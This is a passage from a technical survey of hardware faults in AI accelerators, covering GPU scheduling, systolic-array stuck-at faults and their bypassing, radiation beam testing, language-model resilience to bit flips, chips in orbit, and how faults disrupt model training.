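*New techniques for assessing and enhancing the reliability of DNNs* (Pessia, 2024) describes how the two scheduling policies that Gnad and colleagues compare assign tiles to SMs. Global Round Robin gives one tile to each SM in turn and then starts again. Distributed Block divides the list of tiles into equal runs of neighbouring tiles, one for each cluster of SMs, and then fills one SM before moving on to the next. Neighbouring tiles need much of the same data, so Distributed Block reduces memory traffic.

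Suppose a GPU has four SMs in two clusters, each SM can hold two tiles, and all SMs work at the same speed. The output matrix has eight tiles in two rows of four, numbered row by row from 0 to 7. Global Round Robin gives the first SM tiles 0 and 4, one above the other, while Distributed Block gives it tiles 0 and 1, side by side. If each column of the matrix belongs to one image in a batch, a faulty tensor core in that SM puts a quarter of the images at risk under Global Round Robin and half of them under Distributed Block. The number of damaged tiles is the same, but the errors for each affected image can reach neurons in both halves of the layer under Global Round Robin and only those in the upper half under Distributed Block.

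The share of the work that a faulty core handles also depends on the size of the GPU. Gnad and colleagues show the two policies on a GPU with 28 tensor cores and on one with four. If the work is evenly spread, a single faulty core handles about 4 per cent of it on the larger GPU and 25 per cent on the smaller one.

Limas Sierra, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues simulated five scheduling policies in *Analyzing the Impact of Scheduling Policies on the Reliability of GPUs* (2024) and found that some reduced the corruption by up to 22 per cent on large GPUs. Changing the policy would need no extra circuits, but a policy chosen to reduce corruption might lose some of the memory savings that Distributed Block was designed for.

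After the first round, the policies that Pessia describes assign more tiles as the SMs request data, and the order of these requests can vary from run to run. An engineer who repeats a suspicious computation may therefore find the errors in a different part of the matrix. If the job is so small that the damaged SM receives no tile, there will be no errors.

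## Permanent faults in systolic-array accelerators

In a systolic array like the one in Google's TPU, software assigns each weight to a cell in advance, and the weight stays there while a whole batch of inputs flows past. A permanent fault therefore damages the same results every time, whereas a GPU may give the same piece of work to a different SM on each run. This consistency makes the fault very harmful if undetected but fairly easy to work around once it is found.

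### One faulty cell in a 4-by-4 array

Take an array with four rows and four columns, where column j computes the output of one neuron:

y_j = Σ_i w_ij · x_i

Here w_ij is the weight in row i and column j, and x_i is the input to row i. Suppose every weight in column 2 is 7 and the inputs are 7, 5, 3 and 2. The running sums leaving the four cells are 49, 84, 105 and 119, so the correct output is 119.

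*FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) uses these numbers to analyse a fault in the weight register, the small store that holds a cell's weight. The second cell from the top has a weight of 7, which is 0111 in binary. If the bit worth 4 is stuck at 0, the cell multiplies by 3 instead and the output falls to 99. In general, an error e in the register changes the output by e · x_i, which here is −4 × 5 = −20. A weight of 3 would have masked this fault, because its bit worth 4 is already 0, and so would an input of 0.

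A fault in the cell's adder is harder to mask, because the running sum from the cell above passes through the adder even when the cell's own product is zero.

| State of the second cell | Output for inputs 7, 5, 3, 2 | Output for inputs 7, 0, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 119 | 84 |
| Weight bit worth 4 stuck at 0 | 99 | 84 |
| Adder bit worth 1,024 stuck at 1 | 1,143 | 1,108 |
| Bypassed | 84 | 84 |

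If a four-column array has a faulty adder in column 2, the outputs of the other three columns stay correct because those columns have their own cells. Column 2 uses the faulty adder for every input. For a batch of 1,000 inputs, the array computes 4,000 outputs, and the fault can corrupt the 1,000 from column 2, which all belong to the same neuron. Some of these may still be correct, because chips usually represent small negative numbers with the high bits set to 1, so a high bit stuck at 1 does no harm while the running sum is slightly negative.

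A faulty input register passes a wrong input to the right, so it can also corrupt the columns beyond its own. The error pattern is different in arrays where each cell keeps one output and both weights and inputs move, because a faulty adder there damages only the outputs that its own cell accumulates. Agarwal, Chan and colleagues (2023) simulated stuck-at faults under both arrangements and sorted the resulting errors into a few well-defined spatial classes.

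### Accuracy with a few faulty cells

Real layers are much larger than the array, so software cuts the weight matrix into blocks and loads them one after another, which means each cell handles many weights. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) measured how faulty cells affect a network's accuracy. They designed a TPU-like array of 256 by 256 cells, translated it into logic gates and inserted stuck-at faults at random points in the arithmetic. They left out memory, which ECC can protect, and control logic, which takes up very little of such a chip.

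One network classifies speech sounds in the TIMIT collection of recordings. Its accuracy fell from 74.13 to 39.69 per cent when four of the systolic array's 65,536 cells were faulty.

So few cells do so much damage partly because the network is large. It has about 12 million weights, so each cell handles roughly 184 of them. Each hidden layer has 2,000 neurons, and each column of the array computes seven or eight of them, so four faulty columns corrupt about 30 neurons per hidden layer. That is under 2 per cent, but every neuron in the next layer takes all 30 as inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the faults often hit high-order bits, as in the adder example, and produced values far larger than the correct ones.

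Which column is faulty also matters. In small networks with ten output classes, Kundu and colleagues flipped the sign bits of 20 stored weights in one column at a time. Accuracy dropped when the column was one of the first ten, which the output layer uses, and hardly changed for the others. These errors were in memory, but Sadati, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *DLAFI*, simulated permanent faults in the array itself and also found the final layers more vulnerable. Software could limit the accuracy loss with little overhead by assigning the output neurons to healthy columns.

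Sadati and colleagues found that faults do less harm in larger arrays, presumably because each cell handles a smaller share of the work. Faults therefore do more harm in the small accelerators used in cameras and other devices. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *Late Breaking Result*, built a version of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design, on an FPGA. It has only 64 multipliers, in eight units of eight, so each does about a thousand times as much of a network's work as a cell in the 256-by-256 array. They forced the outputs of randomly chosen multipliers to 0, 1 or −1 while the chip ran ResNet-18, an image classifier. Accuracy fell noticeably as they altered more multipliers, whichever value they used, although all three values are tiny compared with the value of a stuck high bit. Some single multipliers affected accuracy much more than others, with no clear pattern.

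### Bypassing faulty cells

The oldest remedy is to switch off every column that contains a faulty cell and use the rest as a smaller array. The results stay exact, but the array shrinks quickly as faults increase. If 1 per cent of the cells in a 256-row array are faulty at random, only about 8 per cent of the columns (0.99^256) are fault-free.

Zhang and colleagues switch off only the faulty cell. They add a wire that carries the running sum around it, so the cell's product is left out of the total, as if its weight were zero. Loading a zero weight into the cell wouldn't work, because the sum would still pass through the broken adder. The extra circuitry adds about 9 per cent to the area and doesn't slow the array. They call the method fault-aware pruning, after network pruning, the common practice of deleting weights that contribute little.

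Bypassing a faulty cell still leaves an error in the result. In the 4-by-4 example, it gives 84 instead of 119. The error can never exceed the product that the cell should have added, whereas a stuck high bit can add almost any amount. But for a small fault, bypassing is the worse choice, because the stuck weight bit caused an error of 20 and the bypass causes an error of 35. Kundu and colleagues would tolerate a limited number of cells whose faults affect only the lowest two bits of an 8-bit integer, or the lowest four mantissa bits in BF16, and switch off any cell with a more serious fault.

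Zhang and colleagues tested pruning alone and pruning followed by retraining. Retraining uses the ordinary training procedure to adjust the remaining weights and resets the pruned weights to zero after every round.

| Network | Pruning only | Pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) and speech sounds (TIMIT) | Negligible loss up to 25% faulty cells, clear loss at 50% | Close to original accuracy at 50% |
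| Photographs (AlexNet) | Marked loss as faults increase | 8% loss at 50% |

AlexNet does worse partly because it is a convolutional network. The array's rows correspond to input channels and its columns to output channels, so bypassing one cell removes all the weights connecting an input channel to an output channel. In AlexNet's second layer, there are 25 such weights for each pair of connected channels.

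The 50 per cent figure is better evidence of these networks' redundancy than of how many faults a commercial chip could tolerate. The experiment assumes that the control logic and wiring are intact, but a manufacturing process that ruined half the cells would be very unlikely to leave them so. The results at low fault rates are more useful. At those rates, one network lost nearly half its accuracy to four unknown faults but almost none to thousands of known ones.

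### The cost of retraining for each chip

Each defective chip has a different pattern of faulty cells, so each needs its own retrained version of the network. Zhang and colleagues took about an hour to retrain AlexNet for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). With a quarter of the cells faulty, five epochs took 12 minutes and gave nearly the same accuracy as 25.

An hour of retraining per chip is easy to accommodate for one chip, but it adds up across a production line. In *eFAT*, Hanif and Shafique (2023) measured 13.9 seconds per epoch for a small image network and about 150 minutes for a larger one trained on ImageNet photographs, both on one consumer GPU. At five epochs per chip, retraining the larger network for 100 chips would take that GPU about 52 days, and the work would have to be repeated for each new version of the network.

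Hanif and Shafique reduce retraining by measuring how much a network needs at each fault rate, then retraining each chip's network only that much. They also merge the fault maps of two chips and train one network that avoids both sets of faulty cells. If two chips each have 10 per cent faulty cells in unrelated places, the merged map has 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 per cent. The retraining needed rises roughly exponentially with the fault rate, so merging usually adds more retraining than it saves unless the maps overlap. In a simulation of 100 chips with an average fault rate of 10 per cent, their method met the accuracy target on more chips with less training than fixed schedules did. They placed the faults at random, but Kundu and colleagues note that some defects come from weak spots in the chip's layout. Merging should work better for those defects, because they might recur at the same place on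 many chips.

In fault-aware mapping, an earlier technique that Hanif and Shafique describe, software rearranges the network so that the least important weights are assigned to the bypassed faulty cells. This needs no training, but some accuracy loss remains.

### Yield and partly defective chips

The reason for all this effort is yield, the share of manufactured chips that a company can sell. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and a chip works only if none hits it:

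Y = exp(−A · D)

The yield is exp(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 6 cm² chip with an assumed 0.1 defects per cm² has a yield of exp(−0.6), or 55 per cent. If the systolic array covers a quarter of the chip and the company can tolerate defects there, only 4.5 cm² has to be free of defects, and the yield rises to 64 per cent. The bypass wires make each chip slightly larger, so a silicon wafer holds about 2 per cent fewer chips, but the company still gets about 14 per cent more chips to sell from each wafer.

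Companies can also recover defective chips by disabling a whole processor block, which keeps every result exact. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives an area of 6 mm² for a streaming multiprocessor on Nvidia's H100 and 0.05 mm² for a core on Cerebras's WSE-3, so disabling a defective block wastes 120 times less area on the WSE-3. The WSE-3 is a single chip of 462 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², a chip that size would have about 46 defects, so Cerebras couldn't make it without spare cores and connections that route around the bad ones.

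Fault-aware pruning makes most sense for a cheap device that runs one network for years. A cloud provider whose customers bring their own models could hardly ask each customer to retrain their models for every chip. The method is also a poor fit for safety-critical products. Kundu and colleagues write that, for these products, manufacturers generally discard chips with stuck-at faults to comply with safety standards. In cars, the greater concern is stuck-at faults caused by ageing.

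### Finding the faulty cell

Before the system can bypass a cell that fails in use, it has to find the cell. A test feeds known inputs through the array and compares the outputs with stored correct values. Because the data flow is fixed, a wrong output identifies the faulty column. The row is harder to find because, if all the test inputs are 1, an error of −4 in any row changes the output by −4.

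Venkatasubramanian and colleagues solve this by giving the rows inputs that have no common factor, such as 7, 5, 3 and 2. In the example the output was off by −20, which is divisible by 5 and by 2, the inputs of the second and fourth rows. A fault in the fourth row would need a weight error of −10, which is outside the range their method allows for 4-bit weights. So the faulty cell is in the second row, and its weight error is −4.

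With 16-bit numbers, one test pass fails to identify the row in less than 0.8 per cent of cases in a 256-row array. There are only 31 primes up to 127, the largest signed 8-bit number, so a large 8-bit array needs a second pass with different inputs. The ratio of the two deviations then identifies the row exactly. Each pass adds at most two clock cycles. The method assumes at most one faulty weight register per column and doesn't cover adders, whose faults are often more damaging.

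On a GPU, the changing assignment of tiles to SMs makes such a search harder. The regularity of a systolic array also makes retraining possible, because a network can learn to do without certain weights only if the same weights are missing every time. However, this regularity also means that an undetected fault recurs in every layer and for every input. Repeating the calculation on the same array gives the same wrong answer, so comparing two runs does not reveal the fault.

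### Tests on transformers

Most of the evidence for fault-aware pruning comes from small image and speech networks. Language models use a different design, the transformer, and may be more fragile. Sadati and colleagues found vision models more resilient than language models to permanent faults in systolic arrays. In *Robustness against Faults in Configuration Memories of FPGA-based LLMs*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in an FPGA accelerator running two transformers, BERT for text and CLIP for images. Faults in high-order bits could degrade performance dramatically. Their remedy, reloading the affected part of the FPGA's configuration, wouldn't repair physical damage.

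*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) is the closest test of missing weights. The study trained thousands of transformers with up to about a billion weights while randomly zeroing blocks of four weights in the matrix multiplications. This imitates a low-voltage chip that checks its running sum after every four multiplications and discards the last four if the check fails. The study measured the damage by the size of an ordinary model on fault-free hardware that would perform equally well. As models trained with the faults grew, this equivalent size first fell as a share of their actual size, then recovered. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly when run with them, and at high enough fault rates more training data made them worse.

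Bypassing faulty cells may be risky for an ordinary language model that has not been retrained. McCourt and colleagues point to "super weights", a handful of unusually large weights on which a conventional transformer depends. If one of these weights is mapped to a bypassed cell, the model may output nonsense, so fault-aware mapping could matter more for transformers than it did for image networks.

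The results of McCourt and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to tolerate random faults might run on many defective chips without being retrained for each one, although it needs more training data to reach the same quality. They drew new faults for every pass, which they consider harder to learn than the fixed faults of one device. But a bypassed cell removes the weight at the same position in every block of every layer, and independent random faults don't reproduce that pattern. None of these transformer studies combines a fixed fault map, bypassed cells and retraining, as Zhang and colleagues did for AlexNet.

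## Transient faults caused by radiation

Unlike a stuck adder in a systolic array, a particle strike leaves no damage for engineers to find and work around. To judge the risk, they need to know how often particles cause errors in a given chip and how many of those errors change a model's answer.

### How a particle flips a bit

At ground level, most of the particles that cause transient faults are neutrons. Cosmic rays knock them out of atoms high in the atmosphere, and some reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a chip without any effect. Occasionally it hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and produces charged fragments. A charged particle leaves behind a dense track of free electrons and "holes", the positively charged gaps where the electrons used to be (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI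 infrastructure system design*).

Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts. A fragment that loses a million electronvolts therefore frees about 280,000 electrons, which carry a charge of about 44 femtocoulombs. A modern memory cell can flip at around one femtocoulomb, so the charge freed along even a small part of the fragment's track is enough.

Registers and caches store each bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter keeps the other's output steady. If a transistor in one inverter collects enough charge, that inverter's output voltage changes long enough for the other to respond, and the loop settles into the opposite state.

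In the logic between the registers, the charge causes only a short voltage pulse. The pulse dies out if it reaches an AND gate whose other input is 0, or if it weakens on its way through several gates. A pulse that gets through can do harm only if it reaches a register while the register is taking in a new value.

One particle can also upset several bits. Its track may cross neighbouring memory cells, and more cells fit along the track when they are smaller. A strike on a control circuit can corrupt many results at once. For a long time, chips became less sensitive to radiation with each manufacturing generation, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend doesn't hold beyond the 5-nanometre generation.

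### Measuring the error rate in a particle beam

In New York City, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour. A single GPU there might run for centuries between errors, so researchers test GPUs in a neutron beam. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports a beam flux of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. That is nearly a billion times the natural rate, so one hour in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 110,000 years in New York.

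The GPU runs the same program over and over while a computer outside the beam compares each output with the correct one. A watchdog program detects crashes and hangs, and the outside computer can then switch the GPU's power off and on again. Afterwards the researchers calculate two numbers:

σ = errors / fluence

FIT = σ × flux × 10^9

The fluence is the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre during the test. The cross-section σ has the unit of an area and can be pictured as the size of the target that a neutron has to hit to cause an error. The FIT rate ("failures in time") is the number of failures in a billion hours at the natural flux.

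Suppose a GPU produces 100 SDCs while receiving a fluence of 10^10 neutrons per square centimetre, which takes about 48 minutes in such a beam. The cross-section is 100 / 10^10 = 10^−8 cm². At 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the FIT rate is 10^−8 × 13 × 10^9 = 130. One GPU would have an SDC about every 880 years. A cluster of 16,000 such GPUs would have 0.00208 SDCs per hour, or one about every 20 days.

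Random variation alone makes this result uncertain. With 100 observed errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 81 to 122 errors, or 106 to 158 FIT. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes over fifteen hours of effective beam time, but the error bars were still wide because the team had only one GPU, an NVIDIA K40, in the beam.

Scaling from beam to nature also requires the beam's neutrons to have roughly the same mix of energies as natural ones. Two strikes during one run of a program are very unlikely in nature, so two in the beam would create a kind of error that users almost never see. The K40 team adjusted the length of its test programs so that a run would rarely contain more than one visible error. It irradiated only the GPU chip and not the memory chips beside it, so its results can't be compared directly with those for a whole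 board. The New York flux is too low for a data centre at high altitude, where more neutrons arrive.

### Beam results without protection

Gnad and colleagues report neutron tests of three NVIDIA GPUs at ChipIR in the UK and LANSCE in the US. The table gives the share of silent data corruptions (SDCs) with ECC switched off that were critical, meaning that they changed the network's answer.

| GPU | Network | Critical share of SDCs |
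|---|---|---|
| Tesla K40 (Kepler) | YOLOv1, object detection | 8.0% |
| Tesla K40 (Kepler) | Faster R-CNN, object detection | 5.5% |
| Tesla K40 (Kepler) | ResNet-200, image classification | 8.0% |
| RTX A2000 (Ampere) | ViT B16-224, vision transformer | 7.7% |
| RTX A2000 (Ampere) | ViT B16-384, vision transformer | 8.0% |
| RTX A2000 (Ampere) | ViT L14-224, large vision transformer | 37.3% |
| Quadro P2000 (Pascal) | EVA2, large vision transformer | 37.2% |

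For most of the networks, more than nine in ten SDCs changed some numbers in the output but not the answer. A much larger share changed the answer in the two large vision transformers, on two different GPUs. Two models are too few to show that size makes a network fragile, especially since beam tests collect few errors. In a run with a software safeguard, EVA2 had no critical SDCs (those that change the answer), but the true share could have been as high as 31 per cent.

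Google's Trillium TPU is the newest accelerator with detailed published beam data. To assess it for use in space, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested it at a cyclotron in California, using protons instead of neutrons. The beam covered the whole package, including the HBM stacks. While the chip ran a transformer, one SDC occurred for every 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the program. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and in this beam it corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, which gives an SDC cross-section of about 6 to 9 × 10^−9 cm².

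High-energy protons and neutrons upset chips at roughly similar rates, so the proton test can also be used to roughly estimate the error rate at ground level. At 13 particles per square centimetre per hour, a Trillium chip would have about 80 to 115 FIT, and a group of 16,000 would have one SDC every 23 to 32 days. If a chip with 100 FIT answers one request per second, a particle silently corrupts about one answer in 36 billion. These estimates could be quite inaccurate, partly because the protons lost energy in the metal and circuit board in front of the chip.

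### Transient faults in language model inference

Researchers inject faults through software to find out which parts of a language model are sensitive. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults, one per run, into the matrix multiplications of models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. They flipped one or two bits in a computed value, or two bits in a stored weight. On average, the models lost 2.28 per cent of their fault-free score. The largest loss was 13.09 per cent, for a Qwen model solving school maths problems with a corrupted weight.

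Flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage, as the arithmetic of number formats would suggest. When Huang and colleagues flipped that bit in FP16 values, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model on yes-or-no questions fell to 62.79 per cent, while flips in every other position left it above 80 per cent. Sun and colleagues found that no mantissa flip in their experiments produced garbled text. BF16 was the most fragile format they tested, and FP16 was the least fragile of the floating-point formats. Models with weights compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit integers kept nearly their full score, because flipping one bit of such a short integer cannot produce an extremely large number.

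The faults lowered multiple-choice scores by 1.65 per cent on average and scores on tasks that require written text by 3.2 per cent. A small error often leaves the right option with the highest score, whereas in a long text one wrong word affects all the words after it. In one maths problem, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step, and the model carried the mistake through to its final answer. Most wrong answers in these tests looked normal in this way, so a user could miss them more easily than a page of repeated nonsense.

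Faults did more harm when Sun and colleagues told the models to give only the final number than when the models wrote out their reasoning. A model that reasons in steps sometimes corrects its own error in a later step, which it can't do when it gives only the final number.

A corrupted weight did more damage than a wrong arithmetic result. The model reuses the weight for every token (word fragment), while a wrong result affects one token at first and the next normalisation step often shrinks the error. Huang and colleagues found the same for maths and code, but not for multiple-choice questions when the fault occurred as the model produced its first token. That token is the answer, so the model has no later tokens in which to recover. A computation fault at this point cut Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.00 to 79.35 per cent, while a memory fault cut it only to 83.11 per cent.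 Faults in the key-value cache, which stores the model's record of the text so far, generally did less harm than faults in the weights.

Sun and colleagues conclude that designers should protect memory rather than concentrate on arithmetic, but this doesn't follow for accelerators with ECC. They flipped two bits in a weight because ECC can't correct two-bit errors. However, the usual ECC on GPUs detects them, and the program then normally stops instead of giving a wrong answer. Google's beam test is also evidence against the conclusion. Uncorrectable errors in the TPU's HBM halted the test, while silent corruption came mainly from the chip's own logic and memory.

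Studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive to faults. Huang and colleagues found that faults in a model's early and middle blocks had little effect, while faults in the last three or four reduced accuracy because few layers remained to dampen the error. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the layer that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in GPT-2, a small older model. The most sensitive parts were the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the results computed near the input.

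The number of faults probably explains much of this. Chen and colleagues applied error rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and even the lowest means about 124,000 faults in GPT-2's 124 million weights. With so many faults, the later layers can't correct the errors from the early ones. Error rates this high are a better model of badly worn memory than of a particle strike. If the flipped bits were random, about 3,900 of the weights should have had their top exponent bit flipped, yet GPT-2 still classified 81 per cent of sentences correctly as positive or negative. That is surprising, because other studies found that one such flip can ruin an answer. The rankings of Chen and colleagues are therefore more useful than their percentages.

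Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers that machine instructions read on an NVIDIA A100. In all six models, the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, was the most sensitive of the four components they compared. But in the larger of two Llama models, the first block was far more sensitive than the later ones. Engineers who want to protect only some layers will have to test their particular model.

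Sun and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size in Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In each family that Chai and colleagues tested, the larger model failed less often. So the poor results of the two large vision transformers don't seem to apply to language models.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their sub-networks, or "experts", for each token, and a small router chooses which. A fault in an unused expert has no effect. When Sun and colleagues put faults only in the router, its choice changed in 78.6 per cent of runs, though fewer than half of those changes altered the text. Huang and colleagues point out that the router holds less than 0.1 per cent of the weights, so a random particle will rarely hit it.

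Injecting faults into weights and results misses crashes, which are common in practice. Chai and colleagues found that flipping a single register bit caused a crash or changed the output text in 21.7 per cent of runs. Crashes were more common than changed text and came mostly from invalid memory addresses, as with permanent register faults. With eight flipped bits, 85.6 per cent of runs went wrong. This is close to the 86 per cent expected if the faults acted independently, 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, so multiple faults seem neither to reinforce nor to cancel one another. This supports the usual practice of studying one fault at a time.

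On the ground, a particle silently corrupts one request in billions, so an average loss of 2 per cent after a fault is negligible for a chatbot user. The loss matters more in a car or a medical device, and in training, where an error can persist in the weights.

### AI accelerators in orbit

Particle strikes are far more frequent above the atmosphere, where several companies now want to run AI. An NVIDIA H100 has already trained a small language model in space, according to *Space-CIM* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* that the two companies plan to launch a 72-GPU system in 2027. Google's Project Suncatcher proposes clusters of solar-powered satellites carrying TPUs.

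Satellite makers have traditionally used radiation-hardened chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. The alternative is to launch ordinary accelerators and accept some errors.

Radiation harms a chip in orbit in two ways, which need separate tests. A single particle can cause an immediate error, as on the ground, and this risk is measured in errors per year. Damage also builds up over years as radiation traps charge in the transistors' insulating layers and knocks atoms out of place in the silicon, which limits how long the chip lasts.

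Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a TPU behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium would absorb about 150 rad a year in the planned orbit. Dividing this dose by the dose per event in the beam gives the expected number of single events per year.

| Event | Dose per event | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| SDC in the TPU | about 17 rad | 9 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 3.4 |
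| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |
| Crash caused by the host computer's processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |
| Crash caused by the host computer's memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |

A TPU in orbit would therefore have an SDC about every six weeks, roughly 10,000 times as often as the estimate for the ground. At one request per second, that is only about one error in three million requests, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider likely to be acceptable. They leave training as an open question. A training run on 1,000 TPUs in this orbit would have about 24 SDCs a day, compared with about one every 14 months on the ground.

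These estimates assume that a rad in orbit does as much harm as a rad in the beam. But cosmic rays also include heavy nuclei such as iron, which deposit far more charge along their path than protons do. They are therefore more likely to cause latchup, in which a strike opens an unintended current path through the chip. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists latchup among the single-particle effects that can destroy a device. A proton beam is a weak test for latchup, so the absence of such failures in California is only modest evidence that they won't occur in orbit.

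The results for cumulative damage are more reassuring. Over a five-year mission, the chip would absorb about 750 rad. The HBM first behaved irregularly at 2,000 rad, nearly three times as much. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, twenty times the mission dose, although only one chip received that much. Smaller commercial hardware may have less margin. *Space AI* (2025) describes a dose test in which NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer with a GPU, kept working but performed noticeably worse.

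Google launched a prototype satellite with four TPUs on 1 October 2026 to test how well the chips withstand radiation, heat and the stress of launch, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. If the beam estimate is right, and the satellite has similar shielding and runs its TPUs continuously, the four chips together should have about three SDCs a month. A few weeks of data could reveal a rate ten times the estimate, but checking the estimate to within about 20 per cent would take most of a year.

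## What hardware faults do to language model training

An error during training can persist because each step updates the weights that the next step starts from. A damaged GPU can also repeat its errors for weeks before anyone notices. When a trained model answers a request, a wrong intermediate result rarely affects anything beyond that answer.

### Where a fault enters a training step

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. The software then computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions were from the real text. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a given number were slightly larger. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

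If a layer computes D = A · B from its weights A and its inputs B, the step needs three matrix multiplications:

Forward output: D = A · B

Input gradient: ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ · ∂L/∂D

Weight gradient: ∂L/∂A = ∂L/∂D · Bᵀ

L is the loss, and ᵀ means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The forward output goes to the next layer, the input gradient goes to the previous layer, and the weight gradient goes only to the optimizer.

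In data-parallel training, N GPUs each hold a copy of the model, process different text and average their weight gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. If one GPU's gradient for some weight is wrong by e, the average is wrong by e/N. With 16 GPUs, an error of 0.8 on one GPU becomes an error of 0.05 in the average.

The GPUs don't average forward outputs or input gradients, so an error in one of these passes into the neighbouring layers at full strength and corrupts the gradients of many weights. The final averaging divides those errors by N too, but by then one wrong value may have turned into millions. Averaging also doesn't help against the most extreme errors. An error of 10^38 is still enormous after being divided by 16, and an average that includes one NaN is NaN, so a NaN on one GPU reaches every copy of the model.

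The optimizer weakens some of the remaining errors. Most language models train with a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

Here g is the weight's current gradient, and β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. Adam changes the weight by η · m / √v, where η is the learning rate. A gradient far larger than all earlier ones dominates both averages, so m / √v approaches (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂). With the common values 0.9 and 0.999, that limit is 3.2, so even a huge error changes the weight by only about three times the learning rate in that step. But if the gradient was 1,000 times its usual size, v needs about 7,000 steps to return to near normal, and until then new gradients change the weight less than usual.

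### Thousands of training runs with one faulty GPU

Tyagi and colleagues used a method called LLM-PRISM to trace the effects of permanent faults from the H100's circuit design to complete training runs. They recorded the data that a training program sends to the arithmetic units, tensor cores, registers and caches, and replayed it in a circuit simulator with one stuck-at fault at a time. They assigned proportionally more faults to larger units. For each fault, they recorded an error signature, which describes which bits were wrong, how large the error was and what pattern it formed in the output. They collected more than 6,000 signatures and used only those of faults that the chip's protections would miss.

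They then trained GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) from scratch on Wikipedia text. Each run used 16 H100s, one of which the software treated as faulty. From a chosen step onwards, the defect acted in each step with a fixed probability, called the error rate. When it did, the software picked a layer, one of the three kinds of result and a tile within that result, and corrupted the tile according to a signature. The team completed 7,664 runs, 4,681 of them with GPT-2 Small.

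An error rate of 1 represents a defect that acts in every step, and a low rate represents an intermittent fault. Even a rate of 1 is milder than a real hard defect, because a broken tensor core would handle many tiles in nearly every layer during each step, whereas the software corrupts a single tile.

The team measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-2 Small trained without faults reached a perplexity of 28.54, so it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 28 or 29 equally likely tokens. Repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1 per cent, so the team counted any result within 1 per cent of the baseline as unchanged.

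Depending on the model and the number format, 57 to 76 per cent of the runs ended with unchanged perplexity. These figures depend on which error rates the team tested, so they don't measure the chance that a real defective GPU is harmless. Error rates from 0.001 to 0.01 had no measurable effect on perplexity, and damage appeared at 0.05, when the defect acted in one step out of 20. At a rate of 1, the median FP16 run still reached a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5 per cent ended above 192, nearly seven times the normal value.

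The type of value a fault corrupted mattered more than whether the software checked for NaN. At the same error rates, faults in forward outputs and input gradients crashed about 60 per cent of runs. Faults in weight gradients did little harm, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute to the averaging over 16 GPUs and Adam's running averages.

### Four ways for training to go wrong

Software that trains models in 16-bit formats often multiplies the loss by a large scale factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. As a safeguard, the software skips the weight update and halves the factor if the loss comes out as NaN or infinity. Tyagi and colleagues sorted the damaged runs into four failure modes, two of which involve this safeguard.

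In the first mode, spike-and-recover, an occasional fault produces a NaN, the software skips that step, and the loss returns to its normal course. In spike-and-degrade, NaNs occur so often that this safeguard stalls training. The software skips many steps and repeatedly halves the scale factor, which shrinks about a millionfold after twenty halvings, and the loss rises.

The other two modes produce no NaN. In silent degradation, the wrong numbers stay finite and the loss settles above its normal level, but an engineer without a fault-free run for comparison may not notice. In gradual drift, even the loss looks normal, but the weights move steadily away from those of the fault-free run. This distance stayed close to zero at error rates up to 0.005, and at rates of 0.01 and above it grew until training ended. Drift began at a lower error rate than any visible loss of quality.

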